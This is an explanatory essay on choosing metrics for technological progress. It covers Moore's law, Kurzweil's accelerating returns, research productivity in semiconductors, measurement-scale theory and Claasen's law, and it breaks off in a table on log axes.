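# Choosing a metric for technological progress: why doubling computing power does not settle whether progress is exponential or linear

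## Why doubling hardware leaves the question open

Technological progress is the improvement over time in the tools and methods people have for getting things done. It has no unit of its own, so measuring its speed means choosing a quantity to represent it, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the accuracy of a weather forecast or income per head. These quantities do not all grow in the same way. The best-known series comes from computing. Moore's law, named after the Intel founder Gordon Moore, is his observation that the number of transistors that fit cheaply on a chip keeps doubling, every two years in the version he settled on in 1975. Many people have concluded from such doublings that technology as a whole grows exponentially, while others see steady, roughly linear change over the same decades.

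Suppose that the power of computing hardware doubles every two years for 20 years, and that each doubling makes exactly one new task possible. After 10 doublings, the hardware is 1,024 times as powerful as it was at the start, and computers can do 10 things they could not do before. Progress over the same 20 years is therefore exponential if measured by computing power and linear if measured by the number of new tasks.

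### Two kinds of growth

A quantity grows exponentially when it increases by the same factor each year. If x₀ is the starting level and d is the doubling time in years, the level after t years is x(t) = x₀ × 2^(t/d). A quantity grows linearly when it increases by the same amount a each year, so x(t) = x₀ + a × t. In the case above, hardware power after t years is 2^(t/2) and the number of new tasks is t/2, so the number of tasks is the base-2 logarithm of the power.

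| Year | Hardware power | Added in the last two years | Growth in the last two years | New tasks | Added in the last two years | Growth in the last two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | – | 0 | – | – |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 100% | 1 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 100% | 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 32 | 16 | 100% | 5 | 1 | 25% |
| 20 | 1,024 | 512 | 100% | 10 | 1 | 11% |

Hardware power doubles every two years, which is growth of about 41 per cent a year. The yearly increase rises from 0.41 units in the first year to about 300 in the last. The number of tasks rises by an average of half a task a year throughout, so its percentage growth falls as the total gets larger. Each doubling also takes longer, with two years needed to go from one task to two, four years from two to four, and eight years from four to eight.

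The word "exponential" describes the shape of growth without specifying its speed. In a January 2018 series of posts for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), the computer scientist Ed Felten gives the example of a savings account that pays 1 per cent interest. The balance grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double.

Exponential growth can also go unnoticed for a long time. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) recalls that the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes over two years in the 1980s without the general public noticing. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million nodes, also in two years, and everybody noticed. The number of nodes quadrupled both times, but the increase was 60,000 the first time and 60 million the second.

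### From hardware to welfare

Most people care about hardware only for what it leads to. More powerful hardware can give better performance, such as a more accurate forecast or a stronger chess program. Better performance makes new tasks possible. These tasks have some monetary value, which contributes to welfare, meaning how well people's lives go. The shape of the growth curve can change at any of these steps, so exponential growth in computing power need not produce exponential growth in welfare.

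Performance can grow exponentially even when hardware improvements bring diminishing returns. Suppose that performance rises with the square root of hardware power. The 1,024-fold gain in hardware power then produces a 32-fold gain in performance, which is five doublings in 20 years instead of ten. Exponential hardware growth produces linear performance growth only if the relationship is logarithmic, so that each doubling of hardware power adds a fixed amount to performance.

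For some problems, each doubling of computing power adds only a fixed amount to what a computer can do. Mind Matters, a site that publishes commentary on artificial intelligence, gives the example of a computer that checks every possible string of ones and zeros of a given length. One extra digit doubles the number of strings, so a computer twice as fast can handle strings only one digit longer in the same time. If it could manage 100,000 digits in a year, then after 40 doublings, a speed-up of more than a trillion times, it could manage 100,040. Exhaustive search is the least favourable case, since a cleverer method may avoid most of the checking. In his February 2025 post *Three Observations*, however, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, describes a similar relationship for AI, writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

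How much performance improves with better hardware also depends on things other than hardware. Paul Allen made this point against Kurzweil in an article that AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarises. He argued that human-level AI also needs software, which may have to wait for a scientific understanding of the brain that better hardware won't provide. Kurzweil himself calls hardware capacity necessary but not sufficient, but he and Allen disagree about how soon the other requirements will be met.

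The total value of the same ten tasks can grow linearly, grow exponentially or level off, depending on how much each task is worth. If each is worth one unit, the total rises in a straight line to 10 units after 20 years. If the first is worth one unit and each new task is worth twice as much as the one before, the total grows exponentially to 1,023. If each is instead worth half as much as the one before, because people automated the most valuable things first, the total approaches 2 and almost stops growing. In a passage of his post that AI for Less Suffering quotes, Altman calls the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence "super-exponential in nature", meaning that it grows even faster than an exponential. He offers this as an observation, but it is much harder to check than his claim about resources, because it requires reliable measures of both intelligence and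 value.

The last link, to welfare, is the weakest. Felten estimates that several decades of Moore's law made computing about ten billion times more powerful (some 33 doublings), but people's happiness has not grown by that factor. Welfare can also change abruptly. A reader of the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that computers might take over jobs at a steady rate and still cause sudden political change once displaced workers made up a large enough share of the population.

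### The dispute over accelerating returns

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns extends the hardware curve to technology in general. He argues that each stage of development produces more capable methods, which help create the next stage, so the rate of progress itself rises exponentially. Any single approach, which he calls a paradigm, follows an S-curve. It grows slowly, then fast, then levels off as its potential runs out. A new paradigm then takes over, and the overall curve continues. He counts five paradigms in computing: the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He plotted 49 machines by their speed per $1,000 and found that the doubling time fell from three years (1910 to 1950) to two (1950 to 1966), and then to one by 2001.

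He measures the progress of technology as a whole by the time between paradigm shifts, which he takes to halve every decade. On that basis he expects the 21st century to produce about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. One way to get this figure is to count each decade at its final rate, which gives 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460 years. This total also comes from ten doublings, and it depends heavily on the unit. Someone who counted one new task per doubling would count ten tasks for the same century.

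The best reason for Kurzweil's law is that technology is an input to its own improvement. Engineers designed the first computers on paper, but by the time Kurzweil restated his law for Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), they were using computers to work out many of the details of the next generation. He adds that innovation is "multiplicative, not additive", meaning that a better circuit and a better processor design each multiply a machine's speed. His 2001 essay includes a small model of the feedback. Let W stand for the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V for computing power per unit of cost. If V is proportional to W, and knowledge accumulates at a rate proportional to V, then dW/dt = kW for some constant k, and W grows exponentially. If spending on computing also grows exponentially, the doubling time gets shorter.

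The claim about hardware has independent support. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* reports statistical tests on six datasets, five of which go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, a constant doubling time fails the test, while growth with shrinking doubling times passes. But these datasets only measure how well information technology performs its functions. For technology in general, Kurzweil relies on the spacing of milestones, from fire and the wheel to the World Wide Web. That spacing depends on who draws up the list, so the evidence about technology in general is much weaker than the evidence about information technology.

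The opposing claim is that exponential growth in computing power may bring only linear benefits. The main reason, according to Felten, is that people do not value computing power for itself, and every attempt to turn it into something they do value seems to run into sharply diminishing returns. He cites computer chess, where hardware and algorithms both improved exponentially for more than 30 years while the programs' playing strength rose in nearly a straight line on the Elo scale, on which a fixed gap in points stands for fixed odds of winning. His other example, health, supports a milder claim, because he compares its improvement to his savings account, which grows exponentially but slowly. In the Overcoming Bias post *Lognormal Jobs*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that exponential gains in computing could displace workers at a roughly steady rate.

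Progress that has been linear so far may not stay linear. A post on the economics site Econlib (2011) objected to Hanson's view on the grounds that a long S-curve can look straight for quite a while near the bottom, before the curvature becomes noticeable. Hanson replied in the comments that he did expect "a speedup and a big sudden effect" within a century, and that it was not close. The two sides therefore disagreed less on this point than the words "exponential" and "linear" suggest.

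Much of the disagreement disappears once each side states its metric, since speed per $1,000 can double every year while chess ratings rise linearly. The two sides still disagree about how much the current level of technology speeds up further improvement. Kurzweil's model makes the rate of improvement proportional to the current level. Felten asks what happens if designing better machines is like chess, and the rate is proportional only to the logarithm of the level. A machine at level 1,024 would then improve 10 times as fast as a machine at level 2, compared with 512 times as fast under Kurzweil's assumption. Growth under Felten's assumption roughly follows T × log(T), where T is the time elapsed, which is barely faster than linear.

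Felten finds his version very plausible but says that nobody can know for sure. He puts the burden of proof on those who predict a singularity, Kurzweil's word for change so rapid that it breaks the continuity of human history. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, likewise argues that the growth assumptions behind a singularity lack support, though he uses the word to mean self-improving AI quickly becoming orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. It seems fair to demand evidence from anyone who extends the hardware curve, but a confident forecast of linear progress needs evidence just as much.

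### Questions for choosing a measure

"Moore's law" is used for the doubling of several different quantities, so anyone choosing a measure of progress, or judging a claim based on one, first needs to know which quantity is meant. According to *Moore's Law*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, the two-year doubling refers to transistors, and the popular figure of 18 months is a separate claim about overall chip performance by the Intel executive David House. Kurzweil's measure, speed per $1,000, was doubling every year when he wrote. Over 20 years at these rates, the number of transistors would grow by a factor of 1,024, chip performance by about 10,000, and speed per $1,000 by about a million.

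Felten notes in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) that exponentiating a linear series always gives an exponential one, and that taking logarithms reverses this. Calling progress linear therefore means little without some reason to think that equal steps on the scale are equal steps in what is being measured. For example, the ten tasks form a straight line only if the tenth counts for as much as the first.

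The third question is which outcome matters for the decision. An engineer planning a data centre needs to know only about the hardware. A ministry planning for unemployment needs to know about tasks and jobs, and a pension fund needs to know about incomes. A trend at one stage, such as hardware, is evidence about a later stage, such as jobs, only if someone has examined the links between them.

Finally, anyone choosing a metric has to ask how the series was tested to see whether its growth is linear or exponential. As Kurzweil observes, a short stretch of an exponential looks like a straight line, so a good fit over a few years proves little. For example, in the first two years of the ten-doublings case, hardware power and the number of tasks both rise by exactly one.

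## Saying exactly what doubles, and what it costs to keep it doubling

The number of transistors on a chip, the operations it performs per second and the operations a dollar buys have grown at different rates, especially since the mid-2000s. Recent estimates of their doubling times range from about two years to more than twenty.

### Transistors, speed and cost

Moore's original measure was more specific than the popular version of his law. In 1965 he looked at the number of components per chip that minimized the cost of each component. That number had been doubling every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching about 65,000 in 1975. In 1975 he predicted that yearly doubling would last until about 1980 and then slow to one doubling every two years. He listed larger chips among the causes of the growth, so the number of transistors on a chip can double without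 their density doubling. Chip designers report that the industry has fallen slightly behind the two-year pace since about 2010. In September 2022 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, considered Moore's law dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then the head of Intel, took the opposite view.

More transistors do not automatically make a chip faster. Until the mid-2000s, smaller transistors used proportionally less power (Dennard scaling), so manufacturers could double the number of transistors without raising power consumption. When this scaling ended, heat kept manufacturers from raising clock speeds, and they relied more on putting several cores on each chip. Extra cores speed up work that a program can split up, but not a task whose steps must run in order.

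*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) shows this effect in test scores for central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in most computers. The tests come from SPEC, an industry body whose benchmarks use real applications. Performance has improved about 100-fold since 2000, or one doubling every three and a half years, and it lagged behind Moore's law in every period. Improvement in the time to finish a single task slowed around 2005, but throughput, the number of tasks finished in a given time, kept improving at its earlier pace until about 2015.

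Coyle and Hampton then matched the scores to inflation-adjusted chip prices to get the cost of a given amount of computation. Each halving of that cost is a doubling of operations per dollar. They did the same for graphics processing units (GPUs), chips designed for video that now do much of the computation in machine learning, but measured their performance in arithmetic operations per second instead of SPEC scores. The table gives their results as doubling times.

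| What doubles | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip (Moore's 1965 forecast) | 1965–1975 | 1 year |
| Components per chip (Moore's 1975 forecast) | from about 1980 | 2 years |
| Operations per second, CPUs | since 2000 | about 3.5 years |
| Operations per dollar, CPUs | 2000–2005 | 1.5 years |
| Operations per dollar, CPUs | 2005–2015 | 3.4 years |
| Operations per dollar, CPUs | 2015–2022 | about 21 years |
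| Operations per dollar, GPUs | 2006–2015 | 2.1 years |
| Operations per dollar, GPUs | 2015–2022 | 3.7 years |

The conversion matters because Coyle and Hampton give their rates in base-10 logarithms, labelled as percentages. Their figure of 19.5 for CPUs in 2000–2005 means costs fell by 36 per cent a year. Anyone who read it as a plain percentage would get a halving time of about three years, twice the correct one.

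The 21-year figure for recent CPUs is rough. Its confidence interval runs from 12 years to more than 90, and it averages four tests with very different results. The cost of throughput was still halving every six or seven years, while the cost of single-task speed in floating-point arithmetic, the kind used in scientific computing, rose. The SPEC results also come mainly from high-end servers, so they may not describe laptops or phones well.

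The overall growth rate of operations per dollar depends on how much weight GPUs get. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much people used each type of chip, so they tried several assumptions. If GPUs made up 1 per cent of use in 2006 and their share grew by 10 per cent a year, the combined cost of computation halved every 16 years after 2015. If their share grew by 30 per cent a year, the cost halved every 3.6 years. Even with GPUs included, the estimated cost fell only about half as fast after 2005 as before, although the paper's abstract dates the slowdown to the mid-2010s.

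### Faster than exponential growth

These doubling times have lengthened, but the long-run pattern is for doubling times to shorten. In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, Béla Nagy and colleagues studied storage, bandwidth and calculation speed, each with and without an adjustment for cost, and their tests rejected a constant doubling time. They fitted curves of the form y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ), in which α and β set the level and pace and λ sets the shape. The curve is a straight line when λ = 1 and becomes an exponential as λ approaches zero. In all six series λ was negative, which means that growth was faster than exponential and the doubling time shrank steadily.

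A curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date, which is physically impossible, so growth has to leave the curve at some point. The data were too noisy to date that point usefully. Nagy and colleagues also could not show that the acceleration was continuous. The data fitted two other curves about as well: a pair of exponentials joined at a break, with the later one steeper, and Kurzweil's curve, in which the growth rate grows exponentially. The three curves nearly coincide over the period with data and then diverge widely.

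The database behind these series dates from 2006, so it misses most of the slowdown that Coyle and Hampton measured. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Nagy and colleagues used only record-setting technologies. Even so, anyone who extended the accelerating trend beyond 2005 would have been badly wrong about the price of CPU performance.

### The 28 technologies

Many technologies other than computing seem to improve exponentially. Christopher Magee and colleagues at MIT assembled long performance series for 28 technological domains, each a set of devices that do the same job using the same body of knowledge. This work began with *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014). *Food Productivity Trends from Hybrid Corn* (2017) reports that the work covers 71 performance metrics and finds an exponential relationship between performance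 and time in all 28 domains.

Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, give annual improvement rates of 3 to 65 per cent across technological domains, so performance doubles in about 23 years in the slowest domain and 13 months in the fastest. They attribute the exponential shape to inventors combining existing ideas, since each new idea adds to the stock available for the next combination. In their model, the rates differ partly because some devices have parts that interact strongly, so improving one part disturbs the others, and partly because changing a design parameter such as size improves some technologies much more than others.

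Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, call the general pattern the Generalized Moore's Law. They acknowledge that individual products and components often follow S-curves, but regard these as short segments of a noisy exponential. Their metrics are "intensive", meaning they measure performance per unit of something else, such as cost, mass or volume. This sensibly excludes gains that aren't technical progress, such as doubling a data centre's storage by buying twice as many disks.

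But dividing by cost can change the shape of a series. Suppose a machine's performance stays the same while its price falls by $9 a year, from $100 to $10 over a decade. Performance per dollar rises tenfold, and its yearly growth accelerates from 10 per cent in the first year to 90 per cent in the last. A linear fall in price has produced faster-than-exponential growth. The choice of quantity also affects the shape when nothing is divided by cost. A reader of Scott Alexander's blog, Slate Star Codex, pointed out that the power a vehicle needs at high speed rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Increasing speed 2.7-fold, from 150 to 400 kilometres an hour, therefore takes about 19 times the power.

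A ratio does not always grow exponentially, though. Crop yield is a ratio, such as bushels per acre, but yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat rise in roughly straight lines in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, a 2021 critique by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues of an economics paper on research productivity. Intensive metrics make exponential growth more likely, especially when falling costs drive the improvement, but they don't explain the whole pattern.

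The selection of technologies may matter just as much. Singh and colleagues note that domains with direct measurements cover less than 15 per cent of US patents, and that long performance series hardly exist for software or clinical medicine. They therefore estimated improvement rates for 1,757 domains from how central each domain's patents are in the network of patent citations. The estimates run from 1.9 per cent a year for mechanical hair and wrinkle removal to 228.8 per cent for a type of network management software. But the method assumes that growth is exponential and estimates only its rate, so these figures can't help settle whether growth is exponential or linear.

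Progress has also stopped for long periods in some series. AI Impacts' *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023) covers eleven of them, with 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, many of which lasted decades. AI Impacts identified the plateaus by eye, without a statistical test, and did not choose the examples at random. Still, a plateau of several decades matters to anyone planning around the trend, even if the series later returns to that trend.

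### Progress per researcher

All these trends are measured against the calendar, which leaves out the work that went into each doubling. Under Wright's law, an older regularity, a product's unit cost falls by a fixed percentage each time the total number of units ever made doubles. If that total grows exponentially, cost also falls exponentially over time, and Wright's law and Moore's law give the same curve. But if a new factory makes the same number of units every year, its total doubles from its first-year output after one more year, then doubles again after two more, then after four more, so under Wright's law its unit cost would fall ever more slowly.

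The best-known attempt to measure progress against research effort is by the economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the effective number of researchers working on it:

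research productivity = (yearly percentage growth) / (effective number of researchers)

To get the effective number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the wages of highly skilled workers. The result is the number of researchers the money could have hired, which is different from a headcount. It rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. They took the growth of chip density to be constant at 35 per cent a year, so research productivity fell by the same factor of 18, or about 6.8 per cent a year. (The 35 per cent is the continuously compounded equivalent of 41 per cent a year.)

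Research productivity falls in every version of the calculation, but the size of the fall depends on which research is counted. Weighting firms' spending by the share of their patents that concern semiconductors gives an 8-fold fall, and a broader definition gives a 26-fold fall. For Intel alone the fall is about 350-fold, but Intel accounted for only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one firm.

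Bloom and colleagues found similar declines in research productivity elsewhere, at about 5 per cent a year for seed yields and a similar rate for reductions in deaths from cancer and heart disease. They report a 41-fold decline since the 1930s for the US economy as a whole, where the outcome is total factor productivity (the part of output that measured capital and labour do not account for). The blog Nintil, in its review of the paper, mentions a later study by Boeing and Hünermund that extended the finding beyond the United States.

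The conclusion about chips reverses if we measure progress by the number of transistors added instead of by percentage growth. The years from 1971 to 2014 allowed about 21 doublings, which multiply the number of transistors on a chip by 2^21, or about 2.1 million. The number added each year grows by the same factor. Dividing that factor by 18, the growth in the number of researchers, gives an increase of about 116,500-fold in transistors added per researcher.

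| Starting level = 1, except growth rate | Early 1970s | After 21 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Effective researchers | 1 | 18 |
| Yearly growth in transistors per chip | 35% | 35% |
| Percentage growth per researcher | 1 | 1/18 |
| Transistors added per year | 1 | 2,097,152 |
| Transistors added per researcher | 1 | about 116,500 |

Guzey and colleagues make the same comparison with actual chips and get a 64,197-fold increase. Both calculations use the same history, and their results differ because they use different numerators. One can also compare growth in the transistor count with growth in research effort. Research effort rose 18-fold, which is a little over four doublings, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. This ratio describes how the two grew together, but it doesn't show whether researchers became more or less productive.

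### What counts as one idea

The choice between the two measures depends on what a typical research result contributes. Michael Webb, who co-wrote the Bloom paper, defended percentages at a conference that Alexander describes on Slate Star Codex. If a new material makes transistors 5 per cent smaller in one dimension, about 5 per cent more of them fit on a chip, whether the chip held a hundred or a million before. This is a good argument in the case of chips, because an improvement in manufacturing applies to every transistor at once.

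Percentage growth may not work as well as a measure for other technologies. Guzey and colleagues give a made-up example in which the number of wheat researchers stays constant for 40 years. Yields start at 100 bushels an acre, and their growth slows from 3 per cent a year to 2 per cent. Research productivity falls by a third if measured by percentage growth, but rises by 80 per cent if measured in bushels, because the yearly gain increases from 3 bushels to 5.4. Each new idea might add a fixed number of bushels however large the harvest already is, for example if higher yields attract more pests.

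Guzey and colleagues also object that the Bloom paper changes its unit from case to case. For medicine it counts years of life saved, because life expectancy rises roughly linearly, but for crops it uses percentages even though yields also rise linearly. They argue that choosing the unit to match the historical trend makes the measured output of ideas roughly constant. Measured productivity then falls whenever the number of researchers rises, whatever the pace of progress. This is a serious problem for comparisons between fields, but it does not affect the finding that the semiconductor industry spent far more on research to keep the same growth rate.

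Guzey and colleagues also tried to explain away the 18-fold increase in the research effort needed for chips. Leaving out research unrelated to semiconductors reduces the figure to 8, which matches the Bloom paper's own narrow estimate. They then assume that half of the remaining research served other uses of semiconductors, that a loss of talent made the average researcher a quarter as productive, and that ageing firms made research twice as hard. Under these assumptions, the effort needed has halved since 1971. But only the reduction to 8 rests on detailed data, and Guzey and colleagues themselves think it implausible that the number of researchers needed stayed constant.

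In their reply, which the critique reprints, Bloom and colleagues agree that ideas have no natural unit. They claim that exponential growth is getting harder to sustain, and they argue that linear growth in some fields strengthens this claim, because if even linear progress takes exponentially more research, exponential progress must take more still. They had already conceded in the 2017 paper that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" might be a more accurate title. As evidence for that claim, the semiconductor result withstands most of the criticism, but it can't show that researchers are having fewer or less valuable ideas.

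### Rising effort as the normal case

Alexander accepts the data but questions why anyone would find them surprising, since he thinks constant growth from exponentially rising inputs should be the default expectation. He calculates that if US economic growth had risen in proportion to the number of researchers since 1930, it would now be about 50 per cent a year. He thinks growth didn't keep pace mainly because researchers solve the easier problems first. For example, a man discovered phosphorus, the first element found in modern times, by examining his own urine, while discovering element 117 required laboratories in the United States and Russia to collaborate.

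Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* questions exponential growth itself as a standard of comparison, since being easy to write down doesn't make exponential models the right default. Bloom and colleagues used this standard because many economic models assume that a fixed number of researchers can sustain exponential growth indefinitely. Under that assumption, percentage growth per researcher should stay constant, but in semiconductors it clearly didn't.

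Jason Crawford, in *Exponential growth is the baseline* (The Roots of Progress), agrees with Alexander about rising effort but still expects exponential growth. He notes that successful start-ups grow their revenue exponentially while hiring many more people, and nobody judges them by percentage growth per employee. An economy can also fund rising effort from its own growth. If it reinvests a constant share of output in research, the research budget grows as fast as output. Crawford worries most that the number of researchers can't keep growing exponentially if the population levels off.

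The semiconductor figures can be used to estimate roughly what would happen if research effort stopped growing. Suppose that the growth rate g is proportional to S / A^β, where S is research effort, A is the number of transistors per chip and β measures how quickly progress gets harder. Since g stayed at 35 per cent while S rose by 6.8 per cent a year, β must be about 0.19. If S were then held constant, the growth rate after t years would be 0.35 / (1 + 0.068t). Transistor counts would keep rising, but no longer exponentially, as the doubling time would lengthen from two years to four after about 15 years and to six after about 30.

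## Checking what the scale and the axis allow you to conclude

A transistor count can double because it has a true zero and a fixed unit. A computer's usefulness has neither until someone builds a scale for it, and people can build that scale in different ways. Some changes of scale are harmless, like switching from inches to centimetres, but others turn a straight line into a curve or change a doubling time. Readers of a claim that progress is exponential or linear therefore need to know whether it would still hold on another scale that fits the same facts equally well.

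### Stevens's types of scale

The usual classification of scales came out of a dispute about whether sensations such as loudness can be measured. In 1932 the British Association for the Advancement of Science appointed a committee to consider the question. Its members debated for seven years without agreeing, mainly because they meant different things by "measurement". The committee had used the psychologist S. S. Stevens's loudness scale as its example. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), Stevens proposed defining measurement broadly, as the assignment of numbers to things according to rules. Different rules produce different types of scale, which support different conclusions.

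Stevens distinguished the types of scale by how much you can change the numbers without losing information. On a nominal scale the numbers are only labels, like those on football shirts, so they can't show growth. On an ordinal scale the numbers give an order. Mohs's scale of hardness, for example, gives a mineral a higher number than the minerals it can scratch, and any other numbers in the same order would work just as well. On an interval scale equal gaps between numbers also represent equal differences in the quantity measured, but the zero is arbitrary, so you can convert Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying every reading by 1.8 and adding 32. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero, so the only permitted change is to multiply every value by the same constant.

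Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, turned this idea into a rule. A numerical statement is meaningful only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted change of scale. If the temperature reached 100 °F yesterday and 110 °F today, the ratio of the two is 1.10 in Fahrenheit but 1.15 in Celsius, so "10 per cent hotter" depends on the choice of scale as well as the weather. But if the highs on three successive days are 60, 79 and 99 °F, the first rise is 0.95 times the second in both Fahrenheit and Celsius.

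A statement that passes the test is meaningful, but it can still be false. The test is older than its use in psychology. According to Narens and Mausfeld (1992), physicists routinely ruled out relationships that depend on the choice of scale.

### What each type of scale shows about growth

The table applies the rule to a measure whose values in four successive years are 1, 2, 4 and 8. It includes one type of scale that Stevens's 1946 list leaves out, called a power scale here, which lets people replace x by a·x^b. Throughout, a and the exponent b are positive.

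| Type of scale | Permitted change | One way to rewrite 1, 2, 4, 8 | Linear or curved? | Exponential? | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any change that keeps the order | 1, 2, 3, 4 | can't tell | can't tell | none |
| Interval | a·x + any constant | 33.8, 35.6, 39.2, 46.4 | can tell | increments only | none for the level |
| Power | a·x^b | 1, 4, 16, 64 | can't tell | can tell | none |
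| Ratio | a·x | 100, 200, 400, 800 | can tell | can tell | one year |

An ordinal scale records only the order of levels, so any rising series on it can be plotted as a straight line or an exponential. If a technology reaches a higher level in each of four years, the levels can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and 4, which gives steady growth, or 1, 2, 4 and 8, which gives a level that doubles every year. Both numberings are valid because they keep the order. The scale can show only whether the level rose, fell or returned to an earlier one.

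Averages have the same problem. Cristian Larroulet Philippi's *On Measurement Scales* (2022) compares three minerals of Mohs hardness 2, 3 and 4 with three minerals of hardness 3. Both groups average 3. Squaring the numbers keeps their order, but the first group then averages 9.7 and the second 9. Renumbering the answers to a rating question could therefore create or remove a trend in the average rating over the years.

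An interval scale gives much more information. If the four readings are in degrees Celsius, the increments are 1, 2 and 4. In Fahrenheit the readings are 33.8, 35.6, 39.2 and 46.4, and the increments are 1.8, 3.6 and 7.2. Each increment is still twice the one before, because subtracting one reading from the next cancels the added 32, and dividing one increment by another cancels the factor of 1.8. For the same reason, equal increments stay equal, so a linear series stays linear.

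A level measured on an interval scale has no meaningful doubling time, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. A temperature that doubles every year in Celsius, from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8 degrees, rises by 5, 10 and 18 per cent in Fahrenheit. Calling such a measure exponential can mean only that it follows a curve like c + k × 2^(t/d), where t is time in years and c depends on the scale's zero. The amount above c doubles every d years, and so do the yearly increases.

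A power scale, by contrast, preserves exponential growth but not linear growth. A camera maker could describe the detail in an image by the number of pixels along one side or by the total number of pixels. Both are exact counts, but if there is no reason to prefer one as the measure of detail, then detail has only a power scale. If the side of a square image doubles every two years, the total number of pixels quadruples every two years, so it doubles every year. In general, replacing x with a × x^b turns x₀ × 2^(t/d) into a × x₀^b × 2^(bt/d), which is still exponential but has a doubling time of d/b. Linear growth does not stay linear, since sides of 1, 2, 3 and 4 pixels give totals of 1, 4, 9 and 16.

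Power scales often come from interval scales. *What is a Ratio Scale?*, a note on measuring test performance, explains that exponentiating any interval scale, for example by replacing each score s with 2^s, produces a scale of ratios. Adding a constant to s multiplies the new score, and multiplying s raises the new score to a power. A test score that rises by 10 points a year therefore grows exponentially on the new scale, and its doubling time depends on how many points the tester decides to count as one doubling.

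On a ratio scale, the linear and exponential shapes and the doubling time stay the same, because the constant a cancels when one value is divided by another. But a ratio scale for one quantity isn't automatically a ratio scale for a related one. An encyclopedia's page count has a true zero and can double, but twice as many pages do not necessarily contain twice as much knowledge.

### Claasen's law

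In 1999 Theo Claasen was chief technology officer of Philips Semiconductors. Claasen (1999), in *High speed*, asked what the average consumer would gain from endless increases in computing power and bandwidth. Claasen's law, which dates from the same year, is a very short answer:

usefulness = log(technology)

Usefulness here behaves like the number of tasks in the ten-doublings case, growing linearly while technology grows exponentially.

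The law is often illustrated with computer memory. If we use base-2 logarithms and count in megabytes, 128 MB has a usefulness of 7, because 2^7 = 128. A computer twice as useful would score 14, which requires 2^14 = 16,384 MB. But the law doesn't require megabytes, and other units give very different answers.

| Unit | 128 MB in this unit | Usefulness | Memory needed for twice that score |
|---|---|---|---|
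| Kilobytes | 131,072 | 17 | about 16.8 million MB |
| Megabytes | 128 | 7 | 16,384 MB |
| Gigabytes | 0.125 | –3 | 16 MB |

If memory is measured in gigabytes, the owner would double the usefulness score by removing seven-eighths of the memory, which is absurd. Percentages don't work either, because they also depend on the unit. Going from 128 to 256 MB raises the usefulness score by one-seventh if memory is measured in megabytes, but by one-seventeenth if it is measured in kilobytes.

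Changing the unit only adds a constant to every score, because log(k × x) = log(k) + log(x), so going from 128 to 256 MB adds exactly 1 in all three rows. Suppes and Zinnes work through the general case. The equation y = α × log(x) is meaningless if both y and x have ratio scales, because no choice of α makes up for a change in the unit of x. The equation y = log(x) + α is meaningful if we may shift y by a constant, because adjusting α then makes up for the change. If we read Claasen's law in this second way, it still supports the claim that usefulness rises linearly under Moore's law, but "twice as useful" has no meaning.

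"Twice as useful" would have a meaning if we knew how much memory has zero usefulness. Suppose that a computer with 32 MB can't run any program its owner wants. Usefulness is then log₂(memory / 32 MB), which is the same whether memory is measured in bytes or megabytes. A computer with 128 MB scores 2, and one with 512 MB scores 4 and is twice as useful. The zero point depends on which programs the owner wants to run, so it would be different for another owner.

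Even the weaker claim, that each doubling adds the same amount of usefulness, needs evidence. Gustav Fechner faced a similar problem with sensation in 1860. He relied on Weber's law, which holds that the smallest increase people notice is a fixed proportion of the starting level. If people notice a sound getting louder only when its intensity rises by 10 per cent, each doubling of intensity contains about seven noticeable steps, however loud the sound was at first. Fechner counted every step as the same amount of sensation, which makes loudness a logarithmic function of intensity. Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, point out that Fechner gave no evidence that the steps were equal. Weber's law works fairly well for white noise but not for pure tones.

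Stevens got a different result by asking people to judge how many times louder one tone was than another. On his sone scale, each tenfold increase in intensity roughly doubles the loudness. For sounds with intensities of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, loudness therefore grows linearly, in equal steps, on Fechner's scale but exponentially, in the proportions 1, 2, 4 and 8, on Stevens's. The same choice of scale arises with Claasen's law. Each doubling of memory might make a computer 10 per cent more useful rather than adding a fixed amount of usefulness, and usefulness would then grow exponentially, though slowly.

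### Reading log axes

On a log axis, equal distances represent equal ratios, so 1 is as far from 10 as 10 is from 100. The meaning of a straight line depends on which axis is logarithmic.

| Log axis | Equation of a straight line | What the line means |
|---|---|---|
| Vertical only | y = y₀ × 2^(t/d) | y doubles every d years |
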